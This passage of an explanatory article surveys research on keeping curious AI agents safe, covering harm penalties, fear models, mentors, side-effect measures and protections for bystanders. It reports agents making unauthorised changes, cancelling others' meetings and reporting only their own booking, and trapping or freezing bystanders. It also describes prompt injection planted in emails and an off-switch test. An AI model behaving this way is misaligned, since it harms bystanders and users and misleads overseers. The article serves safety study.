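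Some curious robots may avoid the outcome described in the theorem. Practical agents don't try to be optimal in every computable world, and a robot that works for ten years may never reach the long run. But the theorem does imply that an engineer who wants a robot to survive in a dangerous world has to let it leave some questions unanswered. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, though it bothered him that he might be missing out.

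Leaving a question open can be the rational choice. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing at first but may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time and continue forever. The agent initially assigns a 50 percent chance that the second action will never give a reward. Trying it once at the start is worth 0.59 on average, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 percent sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most 0.46. So it stops trying, even though it might be giving up twice the reward forever.

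### Penalties, limits and gates

Suppose a curious robot can enter either of two rooms. The familiar room offers a novelty reward of 1 at no risk. The fragile room offers 12, with a 10 percent chance of harm that costs 50, so the expected harm of a visit is 5. (These numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment. The robot has no task, and η, the weight on its curiosity, is 1.)

An engineer could subtract a penalty for expected harm from the robot's reward, or leave the reward unchanged and set a limit on expected harm, which is called constrained reinforcement learning. A third design is an exploration gate, which removes the intrinsic reward whenever the estimated risk is too high.

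| Design | What the agent maximises over time | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | r_ext + η × r_int − λ × expected harm | With λ = 1, enters the fragile room, since 12 − 5 = 7 is more than 1 |
| Limit | r_ext + η × r_int, subject to average harm ≤ d | With d = 2, enters the fragile room two times in five |
| Gate | r_ext + g × η × r_int, where g = 0 if risk is above a threshold and 1 otherwise | With a threshold of 5 percent, stays in the familiar room |

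With a penalty, enough novelty can outweigh any danger. Raising λ above 2.2 would keep the robot out of this room, but if the room's novelty were 30 instead of 12, λ would have to exceed 5.8. The gate's output does not depend on the room's novelty, which makes it the closest of the three to a rat's reaction to the smell of a cat.

The gate in the table also has faults. It depends only on the probability of harm, not the severity, so it would let the robot into a room with a 4 percent chance of a disaster with a harm score of 5,000, where even a penalty weight of 1 would keep it out. It also applies to each visit separately. Fifty visits at a 4 percent risk add up to an 87 percent chance of at least one accident, so a gate needs to track the cumulative risk. And because the gate removes only the intrinsic reward, a robot with a job in the fragile room would still go in.

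An engineer who sets a limit on harm doesn't have to guess how many units of novelty a broken vase is worth. But a limit on average harm treats many small breakages the same as one large one, and it permits some harm by design. An engineer could combine it with the minimum level of exploration that Caron and colleagues describe, although in some environments no behaviour would satisfy both requirements.

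### Fear learned from accidents

A penalty requires an estimate of danger, which an agent can learn from its own accidents. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, aimed to stop agents from forgetting disasters. Their agents learned from a store of recent experience. Once an agent behaved well, its old accidents dropped out of the store, so it forgot the danger and started having accidents again.

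Lipton and colleagues' method, which they call intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability F that a state will soon lead to catastrophe. Whenever a catastrophe occurs, the last few states before it go into a permanent store of dangerous examples. The agent learns as usual, except that it subtracts λ × F from an action's value, with F estimated for the state the action leads to.

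In one test, an agent earned more reward the higher it stood on a hill, but it could fall off the top. Lipton and colleagues compare this task to that of a robot barber that gets better feedback the closer it shaves. An ordinary agent learned to stay back from the edge but later went over it again. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 attempts.

The method depends heavily on how many states before a failure count as dangerous. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, some agents learned to fear only the last five moves before the pole fell, when it was too late to recover, so Lipton and colleagues used twenty. In the video game Asteroids, fear raised scores and reduced deaths, but in Seaquest scores rose while the death rate stayed about the same. Lipton and colleagues suspect that the Seaquest agent was trading lives for points, which an agent can do when the points outweigh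 the penalty.

They also prove that fear need not reduce reward by much. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy enters dangerous states with probability at most ε, then an agent with an accurate fear model loses at most λε in average reward. With λ at 0.5 and ε at 1 percent, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The guarantee doesn't cover the accidents the agent needs to learn what to fear. The agents also explored by sometimes acting at random, so the experiments didn't test fear against a strong curiosity reward.

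### Lava and ice

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) exposed curious agents to fatal hazards in *From Curiosity to Competence*. Their grid world contained lava, which ended the attempt, and ice, which made the agent slide unpredictably. To leave its starting corner, the agent had to pass through a gap between walls and lava. Its reward had no term for death.

An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most of the grid but often died, because it kept returning to the ice to learn random movements and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded only for control (empowerment) never died, because it never left its starting position. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid and kept away from the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there. It made more discoveries per death than an agent with either reward alone.

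This suggests that an agent doesn't always need an explicit estimate of danger. In the grid, the places where the agent had little control were also where it was likely to die. But Mantiuk and colleagues ran each of these agents only five times, and the advantage was smaller for agents that had to learn from images. The link between danger and lack of control may also fail elsewhere, since a robot can have excellent control over a vase while pushing it off a shelf.

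### Risk is hardest to estimate where everything is new

All of these designs depend on an estimate of risk, but a curious agent goes where it has the least experience to base one on. In the two-room example, the gate kept the robot out because someone had supplied the risk figure of 10 percent. Suppose instead that the gate stayed open until the robot had enough evidence to judge the risk itself. To be 95 percent confident that the risk of a visit is below 5 percent, the robot would need 59 visits in a row without an accident. At a true risk of 10 percent, the chance of that is about one in 500, so the robot would almost certainly learn that the room was fragile by breaking something.

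Learned estimates of harm can also be too low for a reason unrelated to novelty. Suppose two actions each have a true harm of 10, and the agent's estimate for each is independently 8 or 12 with equal probability. An agent trying to reduce harm picks the action with the lower estimate. That estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Each action's estimate is correct on average, but choosing the lower one favours actions whose harm is underestimated.

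Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, found this bias in two standard methods for limiting harm. Over 1,000 attempts during training, the agents' estimates of harm were consistently lower than the actual harm. Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of recent unsafe states and adds a penalty to any state that resembles them. Unlike a novelty bonus, which shrinks as a state becomes familiar, this penalty grows the more familiar the danger is.

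In eight simulated tasks, MICE broke the safety limits much less than earlier methods and earned similar rewards. Adding the same extra cost everywhere worked less well, and raising that cost from 3 to 5 even increased violations, so the benefit came from being cautious in the right places. But a memory of past dangers doesn't help the agent avoid a kind of danger it has never met. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory with existing records in fields such as driving, where collecting new accident data would be too expensive.

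### Treating the unknown as unsafe

An agent could also start from the assumption that an unfamiliar action is dangerous until it has evidence to the contrary. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, describe a method called SOOPER that does this and is very close to an exploration gate. The agent learns a model of its surroundings, along with a measure σ of how uncertain the model is about each action. When the agent plans, σ adds to its reward, as in other forms of curiosity. When the agent acts, σ adds to the estimated harm:

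estimated harm of a step = predicted harm + λ × σ

The agent also starts with a cautious policy that its designers believe to be safe. Before each step, it adds the harm so far in the current attempt to the harm it expects from taking a new action and then following the cautious policy. If the total is below a fixed budget, it takes the new action. Otherwise it follows the cautious policy. The agent can try riskier plans inside its own model without causing real harm, but a simulated attempt ends when the agent would have switched to the cautious policy. This encourages it to look for plans that are better than the cautious policy and stay within the budget.

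Suppose the budget is 5 and the model predicts a harm of 1 in the fragile room, but σ adds 6 for uncertainty. The total is 7, so the robot stays out. If it then learns enough from similar rooms to reduce the uncertainty term to 2, the total falls to 3 and it may go in. The rule therefore keeps the robot out of unfamiliar places, but not permanently.

SOOPER stayed within its safety limits throughout training in all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy came from an inaccurate simulator. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice as much reward as its cautious policy and stayed within the safety limit throughout. This is some of the best evidence that an agent can be both curious and careful outside a simulator.

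The method comes with a proof that, with high probability, every attempt satisfies the limit on expected harm. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the model's uncertainty estimates are accurate, and that small changes in an action have limited effects. The last assumption is quite plausible for a car on a flat track, but less so at the top of a staircase, where a step much like the previous one can cause a fall. Because the limit applies to expected total harm, it also doesn't rule out a rare, severe accident. Finally, the car was reset after each attempt, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets to future work.

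Switching off curiosity removes a reason to do something risky, but the agent still needs something safe to do next. A fallback policy provides this, which a simple off switch would not. For example, a car in a fast turn or a robot carrying a pan of hot oil can't safely stop computing.

Pessimism can also leave an agent with little to explore, so it helps for the agent to be selective about what it learns. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes an algorithm that reduces its uncertainty only where this could improve its performance on a task. It is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about safety, and it returns to states known to be safe if it can't safely reach anywhere informative. A robot designed this way would leave the fragile room alone unless learning about it could help with its job.

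### Asking a mentor

Sometimes the agent has no safe way to gather evidence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which an agent may enter a permanently good state or a permanently bad one. If nothing beforehand indicates which action leads to which state, even a very capable agent can only guess. By some common measures, an agent that enters the bad state still counts as successful, because every action there is equally bad, so whichever one it takes is among the best available.

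A mentor who already knows what to do could help. Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot, it becomes more likely to hand control to a mentor and watch while the mentor acts on its behalf. Otherwise, it takes whatever action it currently believes will earn the most reward. Novelty that would draw an ordinary curious agent into the fragile room therefore makes Mentee more likely to let the mentor take over.

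Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance of it handing control to the mentor falls to zero. The chance falls because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the world and the mentor's behaviour. If it kept expecting to learn a substantial amount, it would keep handing over control and eventually learn more than there was to know.

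They tested Mentee on a grid of a hundred squares, each with a 20 percent chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise wandered at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on only about 7 percent of steps. It also outperformed the mentor, so a mentor can be useful without being good at the task.

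Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the rest of its behaviour has no safety guarantee. It could mistake a dangerous action for the best one available and take it without asking. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) addresses safety more directly by multiplying an agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round to get its score. Even a 99.9 percent chance per round leaves only a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand rounds.

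Plaut and colleagues show that, in general, an agent must constantly ask its mentor for help or it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn by standard methods, both the agent's rate of asking and its shortfall compared with the mentor can fall towards zero. It is an open question whether a human supervisor's behaviour in a busy kitchen is that simple.

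Alternatively, the mentor could watch the agent and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better when the mentor can recognise danger in time, because it interrupts the agent less. But people avoid many dangerous sequences of actions because they would never think of them, and they might not recognise one if an agent began it. In such cases, a mentor who acts on the agent's behalf would be safer than one who only watches and vetoes.

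### Robots with a parent

A supervisor can also warn an agent in advance. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) gave an agent 38 short image sequences of someone approaching a danger and 38 of someone moving in other directions, treating these as lessons from a parent. The agent then entered a simulated street scene where a wrong move ended the attempt with no penalty or warning, but it lost reward whenever its last few views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

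An agent with no lessons lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150. An agent with a threshold that made it easily frightened averaged 129 steps, one with a middle threshold averaged 135, and one that was hard to frighten averaged 108. The agent with the middle threshold lasted slightly longer than the easily frightened one, which Sanchez and colleagues describe as the safest, but the difference was smaller than the variation in the results.

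None of these agents learned the task. Their average task reward was about 0.001 or less, compared with 0.77 for an earlier method that started from a known good policy. An agent that does nothing useful for 135 steps hasn't shown that it can explore safely. With an older version of the fear signal, based on single images, the agent lasted only 61 steps. It couldn't avoid losing a little reward at every step, so it did best by ending the attempt quickly, which is the outcome the penalty was meant to prevent.

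Other researchers have built robots that ask for reassurance. *Eliciting caregiving behavior in dyadic human robot attachment* describes a robot dog that explored a children's play mat and called for its caregiver when too much around it was new. The caregiver's choice to calm it or leave it to cope strongly affected what it learned. Hiolle, Lewis and Cañamero (2014) studied the same idea in *Arousal regulation and affective adaptation to human responsiveness by a robot*, using a small humanoid robot that stepped sideways along a table of coloured toys.

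The robot computes its arousal from how badly its memory reproduces the scene and how much its networks have to change to learn it. When arousal is low, the robot moves on. When it is moderate, the robot stays and studies the toys. When it is high, the robot stops and looks for a human face. Seeing a face or feeling a pat on the head counts as comfort and lowers the robot's arousal so that it can continue.

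Hiolle and colleagues compared a "needy" robot, in which the effect of comfort wore off quickly, with an "independent" one, in which it lasted longer. A program stood in for the caregiver and answered every call after one second. With only a few toys on the table, the two robots moved along it at about the same speed, but the needy one called more often. On a crowded table, the needy robot took 170 seconds to go along it and back, and the independent one took 140. Hiolle and colleagues conclude that the needy robot learned more and the independent one explored more. They infer the difference in learning from how long the needy robot spent in front of new objects and how its arousal fell there.

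Frequent calls could be a nuisance in a home or a factory, although in an earlier study by the same group, which used short sessions, people on average preferred the robot that called more often.

These robots resemble infants who return to a parent when they are uneasy, but the robots' arousal tracks novelty rather than danger. They would stop for a harmless new cube but not for a familiar hot stove. A pat on the head sends them back to exploring even if the person hasn't noticed what is on the table. If nobody responds for long enough, their arousal slowly falls anyway and they start exploring again. That makes sense for a robot learning about toys, but a robot that stopped because of a possible danger should wait.

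### When to start again

A gate that never reopened would soon end exploration altogether. After a short fast or a burst of bright light, rats play again almost as soon as the problem ends, but they may avoid a place that smelled of cat for days. An engineer could copy this by giving each kind of threat its own recovery time. For instance, an alarm could start at 1 when something goes wrong and then decay as

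A(t) = e^(−t/τ)

with the gate closed until A falls below 0.1. If τ is ten minutes, the gate reopens after 23 minutes. If τ is one day, it stays closed for more than two days. A short τ might suit a person walking through the room, and a long one a place where the robot has broken something.

None of the experiments described here tested such a rule, though their agents differ in how long they remember danger. Lipton and colleagues' fear model keeps every dangerous state it has recorded, while MICE concentrates on recent ones so its memory stays relevant to what the agent is doing now. Neither lets the recovery time depend on the type of danger. A direct test would expose curious agents to one hazard that goes away and another that stays. It would then compare agents that use the same recovery time for both hazards with agents that use a different one for each, counting accidents and discoveries.

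The passage of time is also weak evidence that a danger has gone. A cat may leave within days, but a staircase will still be dangerous next week. An agent that stays away never finds out that it was wrong about a danger. It would often be better to reopen the gate when a sensor or a person confirms that the danger has gone, and to use a timer only when neither can confirm it.

Even a well-timed gate responds only to what its designers counted as harm. In the race-car experiment, that meant hitting a tyre or breaking another rule built into the task.

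## How can an agent take account of others who share its environment?

Nobody can list everything that people in a home or an office own or were about to use, the way an engineer can list the tyres that a car on a test track must not hit. Researchers have therefore looked for general measures that would cover harm such as a broken vase without anyone having to specify vases in advance.

### Penalties for side effects

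One approach compares the world after the agent acts with how it would otherwise have been. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave an agent this reward at each step:

r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from the baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. β has to be large enough that a robot takes a slightly longer path to avoid a vase, but small enough that a robot making an omelette still breaks eggs.

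Their measure of deviation, relative reachability, is the average loss in what the agent can still bring about:

d(s, s′) = average over all states x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. Suppose a robot can stand at either end of a corridor with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes eight states, and the robot can reach all of them from the start, when both vases are intact. Once it has broken one vase, it can reach only four, so the deviation from the start is 4/8 = 0.5. With both broken it can reach two, and the deviation is 0.75. A cruder measure, which records only whether the robot can return to the start, gives 1 in both cases, so a robot that had already broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

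Two possible baselines give the agent bad incentives. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes made by other people. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant, where the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own work. A robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, since the vase would have broken without the robot. Krakovna and colleagues remove both incentives by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent also has to predict the later effects of its action. Otherwise it could put a vase on a moving belt and incur no penalty when the vase fell off.

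Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured the agent's ability to earn other rewards instead of the states it could reach. They call the method attainable utility preservation:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Each Qᵢ is the most the agent could earn from auxiliary reward i if it took action a and then pursued only that reward. The scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing. Suppose one auxiliary reward is for an intact vase and another is for standing by a window, and each has a Q value of 10 if the robot does nothing. Breaking the vase reduces the first value to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The penalty is 10 and the scale is 20, so the robot's reward falls by half of λ.

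The auxiliary rewards don't have to involve vases. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough in their small grid worlds. They reason that breaking expensive equipment interferes with many goals, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the one its designers forgot to specify.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied the method to SafeLife, a game with randomly generated levels in which small disturbances can spread chaotically. It used a single auxiliary reward that a neural network had learned. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, reported that this worked well. But Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that such penalties looked promising for some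 kinds of side effect and that important problems remained.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues point out that both measures track what the agent itself can still do, which is the main problem for bystanders. Suppose a robot pushes a heavy box in front of a bedroom door. If it can pull the box away again, the robot can still reach every state, so the simplest version of relative reachability is zero, even though the person in the bedroom can't move the box and is trapped.

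### Changes that nobody authorised

The changes an agent makes to email and calendars are easy to record, so researchers can compare them with what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines collateral damage as the changes an agent made, excluding those the user authorised and some necessary bookkeeping. A user who asks an agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series has not authorised it to cancel the whole series.

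Eleven language models attempted 201 office tasks, and 15.2 percent of the runs included an unauthorised change. So did 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, and checking only the goal would have missed these changes. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for the best model to 25.9 percent for the worst, although the models completed similar shares of the tasks, so the higher rates were not simply a result of getting more done.

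The models did worst when a request was ambiguous. In one task, the user wants to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but there are two with that subject. The models had been instructed to ask in such cases instead of guessing, yet they changed something before asking in 38.8 percent of these runs. In the other tasks, the rate of unauthorised changes was 8.4 percent. An agent that guesses which email to forward may well guess which of someone's files are safe to experiment on.

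This measure does not account for how bad a change is, so a stray comment on a support ticket counts the same as a confidential email to the wrong client. It also misses harm caused by authorised actions. *SEAM* (2026) describes tests for such harm, in which an agent can recognise hazards such as allergies and drug interactions only by combining two harmless facts. For example, an agent with permission to order lunch might read about a guest's nut allergy on one screen and see the ingredients on another, without any instruction that mentions nuts.

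### Counting what others can still do

An agent could also earn reward for leaving other people in a good position. In simplified form, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use

total reward = α₁ × own reward + α₂ × V(final state)

where V is what someone else can expect to achieve after the agent has finished. The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ set how much each counts. If the agent doesn't know who will come next or what they will want, it averages V over the possibilities. When everyone acts at the same time, it receives a share of the others' rewards as they earn them.

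In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a locked factory, and there was only one key. Each step carried a one-point penalty. The second agent followed fixed rules, and the first learned its behavior with α₁ set to 1.

| α₂ | What the first agent did | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
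| Above 1 | Let the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

Returning the key lowers the first agent's total by 1 point and raises the second agent's by 90, so it is worthwhile once α₂ is above 1/90, or about 0.011. Waiting for the key lowers the first agent's total by another 8 points and raises the second agent's by 8, so it is worthwhile only if α₂ is above 1.

A little consideration was enough here because the first agent lost so few points by returning the key. But these agents weren't curious. If the first agent could also earn a novelty reward of 17 by carrying the key off to see what else it opened, returning the key would leave it 18 points worse off, and it would do so only if α₂ were above 0.2.

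Too much consideration can also turn into meddling. In another example, three agents share a neighbourhood, and one loses 20 points whenever somebody crosses its garden. With α₂ at 1, the considerate agent walks round the garden. With α₂ at 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence to keep the third agent out, so the third agent must take the longer path. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also describe a version that counts losses to others but gives no credit for gains. That seems a better choice for an agent still learning how its surroundings work, because the agent then has no incentive to experiment with ways of improving other people's lives.

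All these versions need an estimate of V, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to get a realistic one. They also warn that an agent held responsible for the state it leaves behind may try never to finish. One way to estimate V is for the agent to work out what reward it would receive in the other's place, as in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019). This is reasonable if both want much the same things, but a robot that can't be scalded would see no harm in leaving a pan of boiling water next to a child. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines imagined situations with the step-by-step comparison that Krakovna and colleagues use, and penalises only negative effects. This method, too, can protect people only from harms the agent imagines correctly.

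### Helping one person at another's expense

An agent that rewards itself for a person's empowerment tries to give that person as much control as possible over what happens next. It doesn't have to know what the person wants, because more control is assumed to help with almost any goal. Earlier work had tested this with one assistant and one person, and *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) added a bystander.

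In Yang and colleagues' grid worlds, a simulated user and a simulated bystander each try to reach a goal. They don't compete, since both can stand on the goal square at once and each gets its own reward. They can't walk through each other or move the boxes that block the way. An artificial assistant learns to increase the user's empowerment without knowing either person's goal. The researchers say the assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves the bystander with less empowerment than a reference assistant would, such as one that acts at random.

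| What the assistant could do | What happened to the bystander |
|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | The assistant left a box in the hallway and shut the bystander in |
| Only push boxes | The bystander lost about as much control, although the user gained less |
| Move any box from outside the grid | The bystander lost control again |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for four steps | The assistant froze the bystander more and more as training went on |

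The result was the same with four different rewards. One was an estimate of empowerment, and the other three were simpler measures of how many places the user could reach or how varied those places were.

In the hallway, the assistant could have helped the user just as much by stepping aside. Suppose the user can reach four places either way, which is 2 bits of empowerment. The bystander can reach four places if the hallway is clear (2 bits) but only one if the box blocks it (0 bits). A reward for the user's empowerment is 2 in both cases, so the assistant has no reason to keep the hallway clear. The freezing is more worrying, because nobody rewarded the assistant for immobilising people. It may have learned that a moving bystander gets in the user's way, since the two people can't pass through each other.

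Yang and colleagues then kept the walls and boxes of the original grid and moved the key and goals to make 110 layouts. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 106 of them (96 percent), including layouts where the two people had different goals. The rate in homes could be different, because the researchers designed the original grid by hand with a narrow hallway, and started the user trapped in a corner to make the contrast as strong as possible. But homes and hospitals do have narrow hallways, and software has bottlenecks too, such as a file that only one program can edit at a time.

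The obvious remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. In the hallway example, a clear hallway is then worth 4 bits and a blocked one 2. Across the 106 layouts, this assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and did not significantly change it in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only the user. Whether that is a defect depends on how much help the user is entitled to when that help disadvantages the bystander, and measuring empowerment cannot answer that question. Each additional bystander also makes the sum harder to compute, because the assistant has to know what each one can do.

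The simulated people in these experiments followed fixed route-planning rules. They couldn't complain, bargain with the assistant or switch it off, as real people might if they knew what it was doing.

### Telling people that an agent is exploring

Animals use signals such as the dog's play bow to show a partner that they want to play. An agent could similarly show a light, move in a distinctive way or post a message to signal that it is trying something out. This would protect people only if they noticed the signal, understood it and could stop the agent. No experiment described here tested a signal that meant "I am exploring", but several tested related ones.

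People may notice an agent's signal but miss what it means, and they may also see signals that aren't there. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026), a tutoring robot changed how it gave critical feedback when another person was nearby. All 20 learners with this robot reported that it had looked around, but only 12 thought it had noticed the bystander. Six were unsure and two said it had not. Another 20 learners had a robot that did not adapt to the bystander, and nine of them still reported a change in its behaviour.

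A useful signal gives people the information they need to act. Goyal (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people meeting a robot in a hallway. In the first study, with 45 participants, the robot's movements showed either where it was heading or which side it would pass on. When it showed the passing side, people moved more smoothly and found the robot more competent and less tiring to deal with, especially when it kept updating its choice. Some benefits persisted when people were distracted, which matters because a bystander is usually busy with something else. By the same logic, "I am about to pull this drawer" should be more useful than "I am exploring", although a curious agent may not know much about what will happen after it pulls the drawer.

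A signal can also attract people to a hazard it should warn them about. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) describes a robot in a public place that displayed its uncertainty behind a peephole. Fourteen participants said curiosity had made them stop and come closer. One compared the encounter to meeting a puppy, and four wanted to help the robot learn. Attracting people is useful when a robot needs directions, but if it is unsure what its arm will do next, its signal shouldn't bring them within reach.

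### Who may stop the agent?

A bystander who understands the signal still needs a way to object, but current work on language-model agents mostly treats instructions from anyone other than the user as a hazard. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, planted such instructions in the emails and other records that agents read during their tasks. In one case, the user has chosen a new password, a friend writes that the agent should use a different one, and the agent fails if it obeys the friend. Across 16 models, these instructions made agents fail 42.2 percent of the tasks, and stronger models were particularly vulnerable.

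An agent trained to ignore everyone except the user might learn this too broadly and ignore a neighbour who shouts "stop". The neighbour only wants the agent to leave something alone, whereas the friend is trying to change the user's goal. A designer could therefore let anyone pause an experiment but let only the user redirect the agent. A prankster could still keep pausing it, and stopping halfway is sometimes dangerous. These drawbacks might be easier to accept for exploration than for ordinary tasks, because an experiment can usually wait.

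The agent must also have no incentive to prevent people from stopping it. Turner and colleagues designed their penalty partly for this reason. The penalty counts gains in the agent's abilities as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch can do more than one that is about to be shut down. But the basic version failed their off-switch test, in which the agent had two steps in which to disable the switch. With their standard discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Waiting one step before disabling the switch is worth 249, so the penalty for disabling it immediately is only 1. The penalty is substantial if the agent instead compares disabling the switch with doing nothing for several steps, because doing nothing for that long ends in shutdown.

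### A signal that costs nothing

A signal that people understand doesn't help them if the agent goes ahead regardless. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on 268 conflicts in which the agent's task needed something another task was already using, such as disk space, a network port or a meeting room. In 44.5 percent of runs, the agent finished its own task and wrecked the other one. One agent, asked to book a room for a client meeting, cancelled a team's recurring meeting to free the room and reported only that it had made the booking.

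Failure to notice the conflict explains only part of this. Agents explicitly recognised it in 64.7 percent of runs, and they deliberately interfered with the other task in 68.5 percent of those runs, compared with 36.1 percent of the rest. In 65.6 percent of the runs in which an agent told the user about the conflict, it interfered before the user had decided what to do. It stopped and left the decision to the user in only 19.4 percent of these runs.

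Xie and colleagues describe their benchmark as a stress test, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. The agents could also run every command without approval, and some might have acted differently if a person had been there to answer. Still, if an agent makes a report and then immediately interferes, the owner of the other task is no better off than if the agent had said nothing.

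Instructions helped only a little. When Xie and colleagues told agents that they were in a shared environment and should avoid affecting existing work, the rate of wrecked tasks fell by about 6 percentage points. When they told agents that they were allowed to stop other processes if necessary, the rate rose by about 6 points. An "exploring" label could also raise the rate if agents or their owners came to treat it as permission to break things.

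One remedy is to tie the signal to a restraint. A robot's "exploring" light could come on only when its controller has limited its speed and force. An office agent could enter its exploring mode only by giving up the ability to change other people's files. The agent would then be less able to do harm while showing the signal, like a dog that has rolled onto its back. Xie and colleagues don't test this, but they recommend limited privileges, isolation and backups over instructions.

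### Mistaking a real setting for an exercise

Bateson's monkeys had to tell a playful nip from a bite, and an agent may similarly have to tell a practice environment from a real one. If it mistakes a real environment for practice, it may damage people's property by doing things that would be harmless in a simulation. An agent that makes the opposite mistake learns less than it could.

An agent trained mostly in simulated offices with invented names and files could make this mistake. A real office with a small test database and a customer called John Smith could look much the same to it. The agent may have learned in simulation that damage disappears at the next reset, which would be false in the real office. This failure is plausible, but no experiment described here measures how often it happens.

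Being nearly certain that a setting is an exercise is not enough to justify a destructive experiment. If an agent is 99 percent sure that a database is part of an exercise, and deleting a real one would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm of deleting it is still 10 units. That is too much if the information gained is worth only 1 unit. The designer could also tell the agent to treat every setting as real unless a trusted source confirms otherwise. A file containing the words "this is only a test" shouldn't count as confirmation, because anyone might have written it.

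The mistake is especially dangerous because it can disable the other safeguards. The agent may take a bystander who objects for a character in the exercise and treat the objection as one more thing to experiment with. A stop command therefore has to work whether or not the agent believes the person is real.

### What could replace a playmate?

Animals that play together have several reasons for restraint that an artificial agent lacks, such as the prospect of future games. That prospect doesn't protect bystanders, but people could penalize the agent's owner instead. Suppose an experiment is worth c to the owner, and other people can trace the agent with probability q and then impose a penalty F. The owner has a reason to prevent the experiment when q × F is greater than c. If c is 5 and q is one half, the penalty has to be more than 10, and if nobody can trace the agent, no penalty is large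 enough.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a way for an authority to trace an agent to its owner. The authority plants a distinctive marker in something the agent reads, and the agent's operator passes the marker on to the company that runs the language model. Simple markers are enough if the owner means no harm, but a malicious owner may filter them out. Most owners of a merely curious agent would mean no harm. However, tracing helps only after the damage is done, and it restrains the agent only if the owner responds by changing how the agent explores.

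Playmates also have similar bodies. A puppy that has felt a hard bite can partly judge what its own bite does to another puppy, and empathic Q-learning rests on roughly the same assumption. A robot with metal fingers can't make that comparison, nor can a program that edits files, which has no body. Engineers can supply some of the missing knowledge, such as a force limit for each joint or a record of who uses each file. These measures will prevent familiar kinds of harm better than new ones, and a curious agent is more likely than most to cause a new one.

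The power to leave may be the hardest safeguard to replace. An unwilling dog can walk away from a game, but a patient in bed can't leave the room, and a company can't move its customer records whenever an agent becomes curious. A stop button gives people some of that power if they can reach it in time. People who are asleep or away need protection that doesn't depend on their noticing anything, such as a rule that the agent must ask before experimenting on their things.

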